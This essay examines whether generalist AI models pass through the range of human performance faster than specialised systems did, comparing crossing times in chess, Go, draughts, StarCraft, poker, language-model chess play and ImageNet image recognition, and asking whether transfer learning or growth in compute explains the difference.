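# Do generalist AI models pass through the range of human performance faster than specialised systems did, and is transfer learning the reason?

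## The claim and how to measure it

Since the 1950s, programmers have tested computers against people, at first in games and later in examinations and practical skills. The human performance range of a task is the span from a human beginner to the best human, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems have taken very different lengths of time to cross it. Chess programs took about half a century, while some recent general-purpose models have gone from well below experts to above them on a written test in one or two years. *AI Safety 101*, an introduction to the field, repeats the common observation that AI systems are solving benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare them, sooner and sooner after the benchmarks are published.

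One explanation for the contrast is transfer, the effect of training on one task on performance at another. A chess program of the 1990s could play chess because people had built knowledge of the game into it, and work on other problems could not have made it play better. A model trained on a large body of text might do better on a physics exam because of what it learned from mathematics, computer code and arguments on internet forums. Several other explanations are also plausible, and the two headline figures (fifty years and two years) measure different things in different ways.

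### Where the question came from

The argument is older than the models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, often drew a diagram in his lectures, which he described in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). In everyday life, he wrote, people picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His own line put mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end and ran on a long way to the right. His grounds were anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with perhaps a few small genetic adjustments between them, and the gap from either to a chimpanzee is far larger. (In 2025 he conceded that he had underestimated the distance between the two men.)

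The diagram had no units and no dates. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, added dates in his 2017 post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He wrote that if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, then for all anyone knew it might reach an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. Deriving dates from the diagram requires assuming that the work of building a mind tracks the difference in brain design. Early on, in the comments on the original post at Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon distinguished the design effort behind a mind from what that mind can accomplish, and pointed out that Einstein might be close to the village idiot on the first scale and far away on the second. Yudkowsky granted the distinction but doubted that the two scales differed as much as his critics thought.

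Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that collects historical evidence for AI forecasting, replied in January 2015, beginning with the inference from similar brains. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagined rocket cars of one design, some of which do hundreds of miles an hour while others barely move. A slow car may only have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix. Someone whose home-made vehicle has just caught up with the slowest car has no reason to expect that another afternoon's work will make it as fast as the fastest. Less able humans may likewise be damaged copies of a good design. Harmful mutations enter the population in every generation and natural selection removes them only so quickly, so people would differ widely in ability whether intelligence were easy or very hard to engineer. Grace added that a dead brain closely resembles a live one,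 yet AI passed the level of dead humans years ago without then quickly passing living ones.

Three days later, Grace (2015) reviewed past cases in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*. Chess programs had spent about four decades beating steadily better players, Go programs were on a similar path, and backgammon had taken about two decades. Machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be moving slowly through the human range. The clear cases of a quick crossing were easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic. *The range of human intelligence*, a survey page from her group, AI Impacts, added draughts, at roughly forty years, and the quiz show Jeopardy!. IBM's Watson took two or three years to go from the level of a weak Jeopardy! champion to better than the best, and the group guessed that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least a decade. The group found that narrow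 skills generally took "on the order of decades".

The same page includes two caveats. Most of the cases are board games, and general intelligence may behave differently, "for example due to smaller training effects". This seems to mean that practice explains much of the gap between a chess beginner and a champion but less of the variation in people's general intelligence, which would leave a narrower range of human performance for AI to pass through.

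One of Grace's own reasons why general AI might differ compares the effect of doubling a chess program's hardware with the effect of doubling a human's brain size. The comparison uses Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from results; a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 10 to 1. Chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points with each doubling of hardware. For humans she made a rough calculation. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Because brain size correlates with intelligence at about one third, that corresponds to roughly two standard deviations of intelligence. This might add 300 Elo points, on an outside estimate that she called unjustified. At these rates, covering the 2,000 points between a beginner and a world champion would take about 7 doublings of brain size, compared with 33 to 67 doublings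 of hardware.

None of these reasons is transfer. Grace doubted the wider claim. It was not clear to her that a more general method should progress faster than a narrow one, and a system that simply combines many narrow skills would not improve suddenly overall if each skill passed through the human range at a different time.

Alexander found both sides persuasive, and his most useful suggestion for reconciling them was what he called purpose-built hardware. A girl whose powerful gaming computer is locked to run only Minecraft could build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it would manage only a couple of operations a second, however fast the computer was. Human brains might play chess in a similarly indirect way. The worst players would then play almost as badly as possible, while masters would have found a way to use more of the brain's computing power. On this view, the human range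 is wide in chess because brains didn't evolve to play it, and it should be narrow in tasks for which they did evolve.

That explanation competes with transfer learning, because it makes crossing time depend on the task rather than on the kind of AI. Alexander himself saw a problem with it. Driving consists of recognising objects and steering among them, which is exactly what brains are for, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

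Richard Ngo's 2020 work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *AGI safety from first principles*, most clearly sets out the idea that general systems differ in kind from specialised ones and are not merely broader. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, described a spectrum between two approaches. At the task-based end, developers optimise a system for each task separately, while at the generalisation-based end, a system copes with new tasks by drawing on earlier experience of different ones. His example of the second was OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, but set records on other language tasks without task-specific training.

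Ngo's claim, though, was mainly about which tasks each approach could master, and only indirectly about speed. He expected task-based systems to do well wherever developers could gather plenty of data, and was confident that they would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before generalisation-based systems did. He thought generalisation was essential for jobs like chief executive, where the relevant experience is too varied to simulate and too few people hold the job to supply enough examples. If he was right, generalists should have the greatest advantage on tasks with little training data of their own, and perhaps only a small one on data-rich tasks like chess.

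### The argument in four steps

Put together, these strands give the following argument.

1. Earlier AI systems took decades to cross the human performance range.
2. People engineered those systems by hand for one task each, and the systems gained nothing from other tasks.
3. Generalist models, which do many tasks without anyone rebuilding or retraining them for each, learn from broad data and do gain from other tasks.
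4. Therefore generalist models cross the human range faster.

The first premise has an exception. In more careful measurements published by AI Impacts (2020), AI took over 30 years to cross the human range in draughts and about 20 in the video game StarCraft, as expected. But the crossing was much faster for sorting photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that AI took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained human, then only 3 to reach that of a trained one. This was before generalist models existed, so a quick crossing does not by itself show that a generalist's advantages caused it.

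The second premise holds for chess. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked that a fine chess engine had turned out to need only a "special-purpose algorithm". Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* quotes the passage. The premise fits other games less well. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a survey of five areas of skill, describes GS1, a 2006 poker program from Carnegie Mellon University that used little knowledge specific to poker and worked out its strategies by analysing the structure of the game.

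As for the third premise, today's generalists do not rely on transfer alone. *Large Language Models Are General But Not That General* describes how developers clean and paraphrase text to teach a model about a particular field, and build simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks, such as using a web browser. If a model improves at a task after its developers have built an environment for practising exactly that task, the improvement may owe no more to transfer than Deep Blue's skill at chess did.

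Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Transfer might give a generalist only a head start, so that it enters the human range at the level of a decent student instead of a beginner but then improves no faster than a specialised system did. The conclusion that generalists cross the range faster also requires transfer to keep helping near the top, where the useful knowledge is most specific to the task.

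The argument combines a factual claim and a causal one. The factual claim is that generalists cross the human range faster than specialised systems did, on comparable tasks and between comparable levels of performance. The causal claim is that transfer learning is the reason. The factual claim could easily be true and the causal one false, since generalists also arrived when much more computing power and money were available. Transfer could also help a great deal and still leave generalists slower, if the tasks people now set them are harder than the old ones.

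### Four kinds of system

The second premise combines two separate handicaps. A system may depend on people to write in its knowledge, and it may be unable to benefit from learning other tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had both, so comparing it with a modern language model cannot show which one slowed it down. That requires systems with only one of the handicaps, so systems need to be sorted into four kinds according to whether they have both, neither, or just one of the two.

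| Kind of system | Source of its skill at the task | Can it gain from other tasks? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered system | People write most of it in | No | Deep Blue |
| Single-task learner | It learns from data or self-play on that task, starting from nothing | No | AlphaGo Zero |
| Pretrained specialist | It trains on broad data, then on the task | Yes | PEGASUS |
| Generalist model | It trains on broad data and does many tasks as it stands | Yes | GPT-3 |

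The row for single-task learners is the important one because these systems are not hand-engineered and have no transfer. If they cross the human range as fast as generalists do, transfer is not needed to explain the speed. The most striking example is AlphaGo Zero, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, which became superhuman at Go without experience of other tasks. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky stressed that it had no handcrafted features, had studied no human games, and was superhuman after three days of playing against itself.

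A pretrained specialist uses transfer but still focuses on one task. Google built PEGASUS in 2019 to summarise documents. It first trained the system to reconstruct whole sentences removed from texts, which is called pretraining, and then trained it further on a particular kind of document, which is called fine-tuning. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, PEGASUS then reached human level on several kinds of document with relatively little task data. Transfer should reduce the need for task data in this way. The same survey still rates machine summaries as only average by human standards, because 8 to 30% of those in a 2019 study did not agree with the facts in the original. A cleaner test of transfer would take two copies of one system, pretrain only one of them, and train both on the same task. Such pairs are rare among record-breaking systems, because successive record-holders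 also differ in date, size and budget.

The line between these kinds of system is blurry. For example, a language model trained for months in a simulated web browser is a generalist by the definition, but at browsing it is partway to being a pretrained specialist.

### Crossing time

Crossing time is the number of years between the first system at a stated low human level and the first system above a stated high one. With *L* for the low level, *H* for the high level and *t* for the year in which a system first gets there:

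crossing time = *t*(above *H*) − *t*(at *L*)

Both levels have to be human baselines, meaning the measured scores of described groups of people. "Beginner" alone is too vague, since it could mean someone who learned the rules this morning or an ordinary player after a year at a club. Sometimes nobody measured the low end. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers tested their poker programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, so no one can say with confidence when those programs passed the average player. In other cases, the first system on record is already inside the range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) establishes only that programs reached beginner level before 1987, so it gives the time as "over 30 years" rather than an exact figure.

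The shrinking interval between a benchmark's publication and its solution doesn't measure how long systems take to cross the human range, because a benchmark may be published when systems are far below any human or when they are already near the top of the range.

Crossing time by kind applies the same subtraction to systems of only one kind. For generalists in chess, it is the time between the first generalist playing like a beginner and the first one beating the champion, if one ever has. Generalists could not have a crossing time in chess if all systems were counted together, because hand-engineered programs had passed the best humans before any generalist existed.

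An invented example shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose untrained adults score 30 on an exam, trained adults 60, working professionals 80 and the best human 90, and the best AI systems have scored as follows:

| Year | Best AI score | Training compute (first system = 1) | Researcher-years spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 30 | 1 | 20 |
| 2012 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 2018 | 80 | 10,000 | 160 |
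| 2020 | 92 | 1,000,000 | 560 |

On this exam, AI took 20 years to go from the level of an untrained adult to better than the best human. The time falls to 8 years if we start at trained adults, and to 6 if we also stop at working professionals. All three are fair measures of how long AI took to cross the human range. But comparing the 20 years for this exam with 6 years for another, without checking that both use the same start and end levels, would show a speed-up that might not exist.

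The unit used to measure speed matters as much. The last step in the table was the quickest in calendar time, taking 2 years after steps of 12 and 6. Each of the three steps took the same hundredfold increase in compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. The last step was the slowest in research effort, taking 400 researcher-years, compared with 40 and 100 for the first two.

The literature reports that AI took over 30 years to pass through the human range at Go, and also that AlphaGo Zero did so in three days. The 30 years are the time the field took to get from the first program at beginner level to the first superhuman one. The three days are one system's training time, which leaves out the decades of research that made such a system possible. It is therefore a mistake to compare the three days with chess's half-century, or with the two years that a line of language models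 spends on an exam.

Now suppose that the first three systems in the table were programs for this exam alone, and that the 2020 system was a generalist whose predecessor had scored 30 in 2018 on 100 units of compute. The generalists then crossed the whole range in 2 years, while the specialised programs took 18 years to get from 30 to 80. Compute grew ten-thousandfold in both cases, over 2 years for the generalists and 18 for the specialised programs. The generalists improved slightly more for the same growth in compute, but nearly all of the difference in speed came from how fast compute was added.

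Calendar time, in other words, has two parts:

years to cross = orders of magnitude of compute needed ÷ orders of magnitude added per year

The top of the fraction is highly uncertain even for AI in general. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* discusses an estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson of the gap in effective compute between AI that could do 20% of human jobs and AI that could do all of them. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Judging by brain size, the difference between less and more able humans is under one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), which is close to Yudkowsky's picture. Davidson's range for the gap is 1 to 9 orders of magnitude, with most weight around 4. If effective compute grew by one order of magnitude a year, crossing the gap would take one to nine years.

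If transfer works as the argument supposes, it makes the numerator smaller, because a model that already knows a good deal needs less additional training to get from beginner to champion. More money and better chips make the denominator larger. Either change could shorten the crossing time, so calendar dates alone cannot establish that transfer is the cause.

The two parts are not fully independent, because a company can justify spending far more on one model with a thousand uses than on a program that only plays chess. Generality would then speed up crossings of the human range by raising budgets, even if no skill transferred between tasks. Generality also makes speed harder to measure in compute. Nobody has settled whether to count all of a generalist's training compute towards an exam it passes, or only a share, and that choice can decide whether the generalist looks faster than the specialist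 or much slower.

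## Chess, Go and other games

Games provide the longest records of AI performance against people, and they supply most of the cases the argument relies on in which AI passed slowly through the human range. AI Impacts (2020) dated this passage in chess, Go, draughts and StarCraft, and Asher Ellis's *AI Performance on Human Tasks* did the same for a form of poker.

| Game | Low level | High level | Years |
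|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best human, 2017 | Over 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the world champion, 1994 | About 38, at least 33 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Limit Texas hold'em poker | Above average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |

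The five figures don't measure quite the same thing. The high level ranges from strong professional play to play that nobody can beat, and some dates are much more certain than others.

### How firm the dates are

Chess has the best evidence, because players have numerical ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes an Elo rating of 800 as beginner level. An average player has about 1500 and a professional about 2200, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The start date of 1957 comes from a graph in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a program at about 800 that year but gives no source. This was probably Alex Bernstein's program, the first that could play a complete game. The crossing ended 49 years later, in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers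 and Garry Kasparov held the human record at 2851. Using Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov as the end date would shorten the crossing to 40 years, but winning one match does not show that a program is the stronger player overall.

In Go, the early dates are informed guesses, because programs did not enter human tournaments and so had no ratings. The end date is better supported. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and by October a newer version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the one that had beaten him. AI Impacts points out that the newer version would be the favourite against Ke even if the May version would normally have beaten him in only a little over one game in nine.

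The date when programs overtook the best human player is less clear in draughts. Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated his program on television in February 1956, when it could easily beat novices. In 1994 Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. Chinook became champion without winning a game in the match, so AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) concludes only that it was close to the level of the best player. In 2007 Chinook's developers removed the doubt by working out a perfect strategy that guarantees either side at least a draw from the starting position.

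The StarCraft figure is the weakest of the five. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), Rick Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, dates the start of the crossing to the game's release in 1998, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. He dates the end to December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional player MaNa 5–0. Korzekwa claims only that AlphaStar reached a high professional level, because MaNa had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings. AlphaStar also played StarCraft II, which came out in 2010, rather than the original game, and a crossing time for the sequel alone could not be more than about eight years.

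Many players also objected that AlphaStar had won because it controlled the game faster and more accurately than any human could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, mostly agreed, though he found the comparison harder than it looked. DeepMind later limited the program to 22 actions per five seconds and made it move its view around the map as people do. Under those limits it still ranked above 99.8% of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*.

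Ellis's poker crossing lasts 18 years, from Loki in 1997 to Cepheus in January 2015. Loki was already better than the average player, so this period leaves out the lower half of the human range. Cepheus was the first program that no opponent could expect to beat at limit hold'em, a version of poker with fixed bet sizes. Programs reached professional level much earlier. In 2007 Polaris narrowly lost to two professionals but beat a team of six, which would make the crossing about ten years.

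### What people built into Deep Blue and Chinook

Deep Blue had four main components. Its search listed the legal moves, the replies to each of them, the replies to those replies and so on, assuming that each side would choose its best move. IBM designed special chips for this, and the machine examined more than 100 million positions a second. The search still rarely reached the end of a game, so Deep Blue needed an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by features such as the value of each side's remaining pieces and the safety of its king. Engineers gave it about 8,000 such features and set many of their weights by hand. Grandmasters helped to prepare its opening book, a stored set of good first moves. Endgame tables gave the exact result for positions with only a few pieces left.

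Chinook had the same four components on a smaller scale. Its evaluation function counted pieces, kings, trapped kings and pieces with a clear run to promotion, and its developers adjusted the weights by hand. Its endgame tables covered every position with eight pieces or fewer.

Only some of this is human knowledge of the game. A computer can work out endgame tables without human advice by working backwards from finished positions, and much the same search procedure serves for chess and draughts. People wrote what players had learned over centuries into the evaluation function and the opening book. Chinook's count of trapped kings was no use in a chess program, so the second premise of the argument describes both machines well.

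That description fits Samuel's draughts program less well. In the 1950s the program already adjusted the weights in its evaluation function by playing against a copy of itself, although Samuel had chosen most of the features. Learning from self-play was available, in a primitive form, throughout the period in which draughts programs passed through the human range, but the program that reached the top of that range was tuned by hand.

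Poker programs moved away from hand-written knowledge well before Go programs did. Loki counted how many hands could beat its own and bet accordingly. Polaris and Cepheus used counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program works through the possible courses of a game repeatedly. At each decision, it calculates the "regret" for each alternative action, meaning how much better that action would have done, and then chooses actions with high regret more often. With enough repetitions in a two-player game, this approaches a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Cepheus learned to bluff this way from the rules alone, with no transfer from other tasks.

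Chess programs also took as long as they did to cross the human range partly because they needed faster hardware. The Swedish list begins in 1984 with a home chess computer rated 1631, which had a 4 MHz processor. By 2005, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the program Shredder 9 had passed human level on a 1200 MHz processor. Clock speed had increased 300-fold, or a little over eight doublings. At the 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling that Grace used, this explains about 250 to 500 points of a rise of roughly 1,200. The later processor also did more work in each cycle. If it did ten times as much, hardware would account for another 100 to 200 points, bringing its total share to roughly 30% to 60% of the rise.

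Tests of more recent programs agree with the calculation above that hand-written improvements were responsible for perhaps half of the progress. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, from about a decade apart. It attributes 189 points of the improvement to hardware, which is 30% or 50% of the total depending on how it is measured, and the rest to better algorithms. The tests used fast games and programs that were already far above any human, so they are only a rough guide to the years before 2006.

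### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for Go, where the value of a stone depends on the whole board, so AlphaGo learned one. DeepMind first trained a neural network on records of human games to predict strong players' moves, then improved it by having it play against itself. A second network learned to estimate which side would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo's search followed moves that the first network rated highly and evaluated the resulting positions largely with the second.

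Progress was then very quick. DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first victory over a professional in January 2016. In March, AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade. Tyson (2016) reported Lee's only win while the match was still under way. The victory over Ke Jie came 14 months later.

This version of AlphaGo still relied heavily on people because it began by learning from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used none, and two months later AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

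1. A neural network starts with random settings. Given a position, it produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. At first both are worthless, and the program plays almost at random.
2. Before each move, a search looks ahead along the lines that the network prefers. Looking ahead shows that some moves are better or worse than the network had estimated, so the search ends with a better set of probabilities than it started with.
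3. When the game is over, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards those of the search, and its estimates towards the actual result.
4. The improved network plays the next games, which makes the search better in turn.

AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules, a way of representing the board, a search method and a network design, but no opening moves, piece values or endgame tables. According to Wikipedia, cited in Sereda's *LLMs and path autonomy*, AlphaZero had a higher rating than Stockfish 8 after four hours of training. AI Impacts puts its 2017 rating at just under 3500, about 600 points above Carlsen's best. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero reached the same standard without being given the rules.

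AlphaZero is a general method, but DeepMind used it to train a separate network for each game. Each network started from random settings, so the Go network could not use anything the chess network had learned.

AlphaZero therefore shared only one of Deep Blue's two handicaps, the lack of transfer. If that had kept the older programs slow, AlphaZero should have been slow too. Its faster progress is evidence that dependence on human engineering was the more serious handicap, at least in games like these.

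A defender of transfer can reply that AlphaZero's four hours, like AlphaGo Zero's three days, exclude the decades of research that came first. AlphaZero also used about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its practice games. Generating the same games on one chip would have taken more than two years. Single-task learners also look slow if we time them as a group. Samuel's program learned part of its game in the 1950s, and for decades afterwards programs that learned for themselves were weaker than hand-built ones.

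This reply does little to support transfer as the explanation, though, because generalist models also arrived late and were built with the same research and the same kind of chips. If a late start makes a system's passage through the human range look quick, that applies to language models as much as to AlphaZero, and it is a possible explanation for their speed other than transfer.

A better defence is that board games are unusually easy to learn without transfer. The rules are exact, the result is clear and a computer can quickly play millions of practice games. Ngo expected specialised systems to do well on data-rich tasks like these. Even StarCraft was harder in this respect, and AlphaStar first trained on recordings of professional matches before its versions played one another. AlphaZero shows that transfer is unnecessary when a system can easily generate as much practice as it needs,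 but that might not hold for a task nobody can simulate, such as diagnosing a rare disease.

### Language models at chess

Chess also allows a more direct test of generalists, timed separately from the specialised programs. Language models started from below beginner level.

The first attempts date from 2020. The *'AI chess' directory* lists several papers and posts from that year on chess-playing versions of GPT-2. One team trained GPT-2 further on records of games. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that the resulting model failed to complete a single game against Stockfish's weakest setting, rated about 1300, because it kept making illegal moves. In 2023, a version of GPT-3.5 played at an estimated rating of 1750.

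The chessbenchllm website's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* now rates about 140 versions and settings of language models on one scale, so readers can follow the models' progress through the range of human performance. Each model receives the position and the earlier moves as text and must reply with a move. According to chessbenchllm, a model that makes an illegal move gets one more try and forfeits the game if that move is also illegal. The ratings approximate those of Lichess, an online chess site, and run higher than those of the international chess federation, FIDE. A program that picks legal moves at random has a fixed rating of 400.

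| Model and thinking setting | Released | Rating | First attempts that were legal | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Nov 2022 | −500 | 47.8% | 299 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 6 | 86.9% | 204 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Sep 2023 | 1643 | 99.6% | 118 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 148 | 92.9% | 83 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1334 | 99.2% | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | Nov 2025 | 1963 | 99.7% | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | Feb 2026 | 2178 | 99.7% | 18 |
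| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Sep 2026 | 1996 | 99.5% | 61 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 99.8% | 13 |

The early models did worse than random play mainly because they often attempted illegal moves. At GPT-4's rate, a game of 40 moves would include about five illegal attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was an exception. It was an older type of model that continues whatever text it receives, including a list of chess moves, and no other general model on the list overtook it until November 2025.

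Other tests show the same weakness. In 2024 the independent researcher Maxim Saplin had language models play 30 games each against a program that moved at random. None of them won a game, even though they could ask for a list of legal moves. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 44 models. Ordinary models won 0.7% of their games, while reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, won 45.4%. The ordinary models lost 72% of their games through mistakes in following the instructions, such as choosing an action that did not exist. Only a version of o3 won all 30 games. The researchers also had a cheaper setting of o3 play a proper chess program, and estimated the model's rating at 758 on the chess.com scale, slightly above the site's average.

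In August 2025 Google and its subsidiary Kaggle held an exhibition tournament for eight general-purpose models, the first event of a project called Game Arena. The models received only text, had no tools and got no help checking whether their moves were legal. OpenAI's o3 won. The organisers ranked the models on more than 40 games between each pair and estimated human-equivalent ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for the runner-up, Grok 4, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025). Chessdom added that a program needs about 3000 to enter the main championship for chess engines. By February 2026 Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had taken the top two places. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, called this a significant improvement on the Gemini 2.5 models.

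These ratings come from different groups of players and can't be compared directly, according to the text of Saplin's leaderboard in a copy posted by elwell (*LLM Chess*). Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating, for example, differs by hundreds of points between leaderboards. In April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed it at 1869 on one leaderboard, and another issue of Doroshenko's newsletter gave 1511 on Saplin's. The chessbenchllm list has it at 2178.

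The best of these models have passed the level of an ordinary club player. It is still unclear whether any has reached master level, which usually requires a FIDE rating of at least 2200. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating converts to about 2130 on the FIDE scale, but it has played only 13 games, so the margin of error runs from decent club level to comfortably within master level. GPT-6 Astra has played 61 games, and its rating converts to about 1760. None is close to the best human. Against Carlsen at his peak, a player rated 2130 would score, on average, little more than one point in a hundred games.

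Generalists have nevertheless covered the lower part of the range quickly. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was the first on the list above beginner level, in September 2023, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a FIDE equivalent of about 2040 two and a half years later, in February 2026. Hand-engineered programs took around 25 years to cover a similar distance, from a rating of 800 in 1957 to an American master's rating in 1983, earned by Belle, a machine from Bell Labs. They took another 23 years to get from master level to better than the best human, and generalists have barely begun on that part. The top generalist rating has risen by only 65 points since February, well within the margin of error, though nine months is too short to call this a plateau.

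None of this play relied on a chess engine. When a language model does have one, its rating is little evidence of the model's own ability. In October 2026 a Princeton group released Queen, a small language model that contains a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Queen is rated 2697, but Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that without the engine's network it was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

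Training on game records is harder to rule out. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that GPT-4's training text included chess games selected from players rated at least 1800. Developers have said little about chess in the 2026 models' training, but any large collection of web pages contains many games and much commentary on them. Records alone were not enough, since GPT-4 was trained on them and still played worse than a player choosing moves at random.

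Training a model directly on chess greatly improves its play. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* estimates that a version of the language model Llama, trained for chess, plays at a rating of 2630, stronger than about nine in ten grandmasters. *ChessArena* (2025) found that a small model tuned on chess ranked fifth, ahead of several entries from much larger general models, when the prompt listed the legal moves. Without the list, 31% of the small model's moves were illegal and it fell to 28th.

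The design of a language model does not prevent it from playing chess at grandmaster level. Models that fall short of that level seem to lack enough chess training, which is roughly what one would expect if transfer learning provides only a head start.

The best evidence for transfer is the success of reasoning models. On the chessbenchllm list, Gemini 3 Flash is rated 328 with minimal thinking, 649 with a little and 1866 with a moderate amount. If companies teach models to reason mainly on mathematics and programming, much of that gain is skill carried over from other tasks. But more thinking also means more computation on every move, which always helped chess engines too. The ratings of OpenAI's successive models are also hard to square with a smooth transfer of general ability. GPT-5.1 is rated 1430 at its high setting, but GPT-5.5, released five months later, scores only 501 at its best-performing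 setting above "low", and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1587. If OpenAI included chess practice in the training of some of these models but not others, that would explain the swings more easily than transfer does.

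## Recognising photographs and reading medical images

Image-recognition systems need photographs that people have correctly labelled, whereas a chess program can generate its own practice games. This makes image recognition a harder test than a board game for systems without transfer learning. Even so, on the best-known image-recognition benchmark, specialised systems went from the level of untrained people to that of a trained person in three years.

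The test uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs introduced in 2009, each labelled with a noun. An annual contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 of these nouns as categories. *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (2016) reports that the contest had 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for checking a system during development and 100,000 for the final test.

For each photograph, a system names five categories, and its answer counts as right if the official category is one of the five. Researchers call the share of right answers top-5 accuracy and the share of wrong ones top-5 error. Systems get five guesses because a photograph may show several things, such as a dog on a sofa, while its official label names only one. Random guessing would be right about once in 200 photographs.

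AI systems took from 2012 to 2015 to cross the human range. The 14 years that AI Impacts counts before then are the time it took to reach the bottom of that range, starting from LeNet, an early neural network from 1998.

### Six people and a lot of dog breeds

Both human levels were estimated from very few people. For the untrained level, five people took the test, all of them members of AI Impacts or their friends. They had no time limit and stopped when they ran out of patience. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81% (a 19% error rate).

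The trained level comes from one man, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who built a web page that displayed 13 example images for each category, practised, and then labelled 1,500 test images. He recalls on his website that the exercise took "a lot of learning about dog breeds". *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, his post from September 2014, put his error at 5.1%, against 6.8% on the same images for GoogLeNet, that year's leading system. A second trained annotator did worse than Karpathy.

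He was tested on 1,500 images, so chance alone could have moved his error rate by about one percentage point either way. The first Microsoft system to score better than him, in February 2015, had an error rate of 4.94%, and a gap that small could be due to chance. Microsoft's next system reached 3.6% that December, which was clearly better than his score, so 2015 is still the right end date.

The date when systems entered the human range is less certain. The least accurate of the five untrained people had an error rate of 26%, which the contest's winner matched in 2011. The most accurate had an error rate of 11%, which systems had beaten by 2014. Systems could therefore have taken anywhere from about one to four years to cross the range, depending on which of these five acquaintances we treat as the typical beginner. Nobody knows how well the best human would do, because hardly anyone practises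 sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

Asher Ellis, in *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, looked at the same contest and got different times because he chose different endpoints.

| | AI Impacts | Ellis |
|---|---|---|
| Low level | 19% error, 2012 | About 10% error, 2013 |
| Karpathy's 5.1% error | "Trained human", 2015 | "Average human", 2015 |
| High level | 5.1% error, 2015 | About 2.5% error, 2017 |
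| Years from low to high | 3 | 4 |

Ellis took Karpathy's error as the human average, then doubled it for a beginner and halved it for superhuman performance. No one measured a person at either of those levels, and an average person makes far more mistakes than Karpathy did. AI Impacts' figure of three years is better because both ends of its range are scores that real people got.

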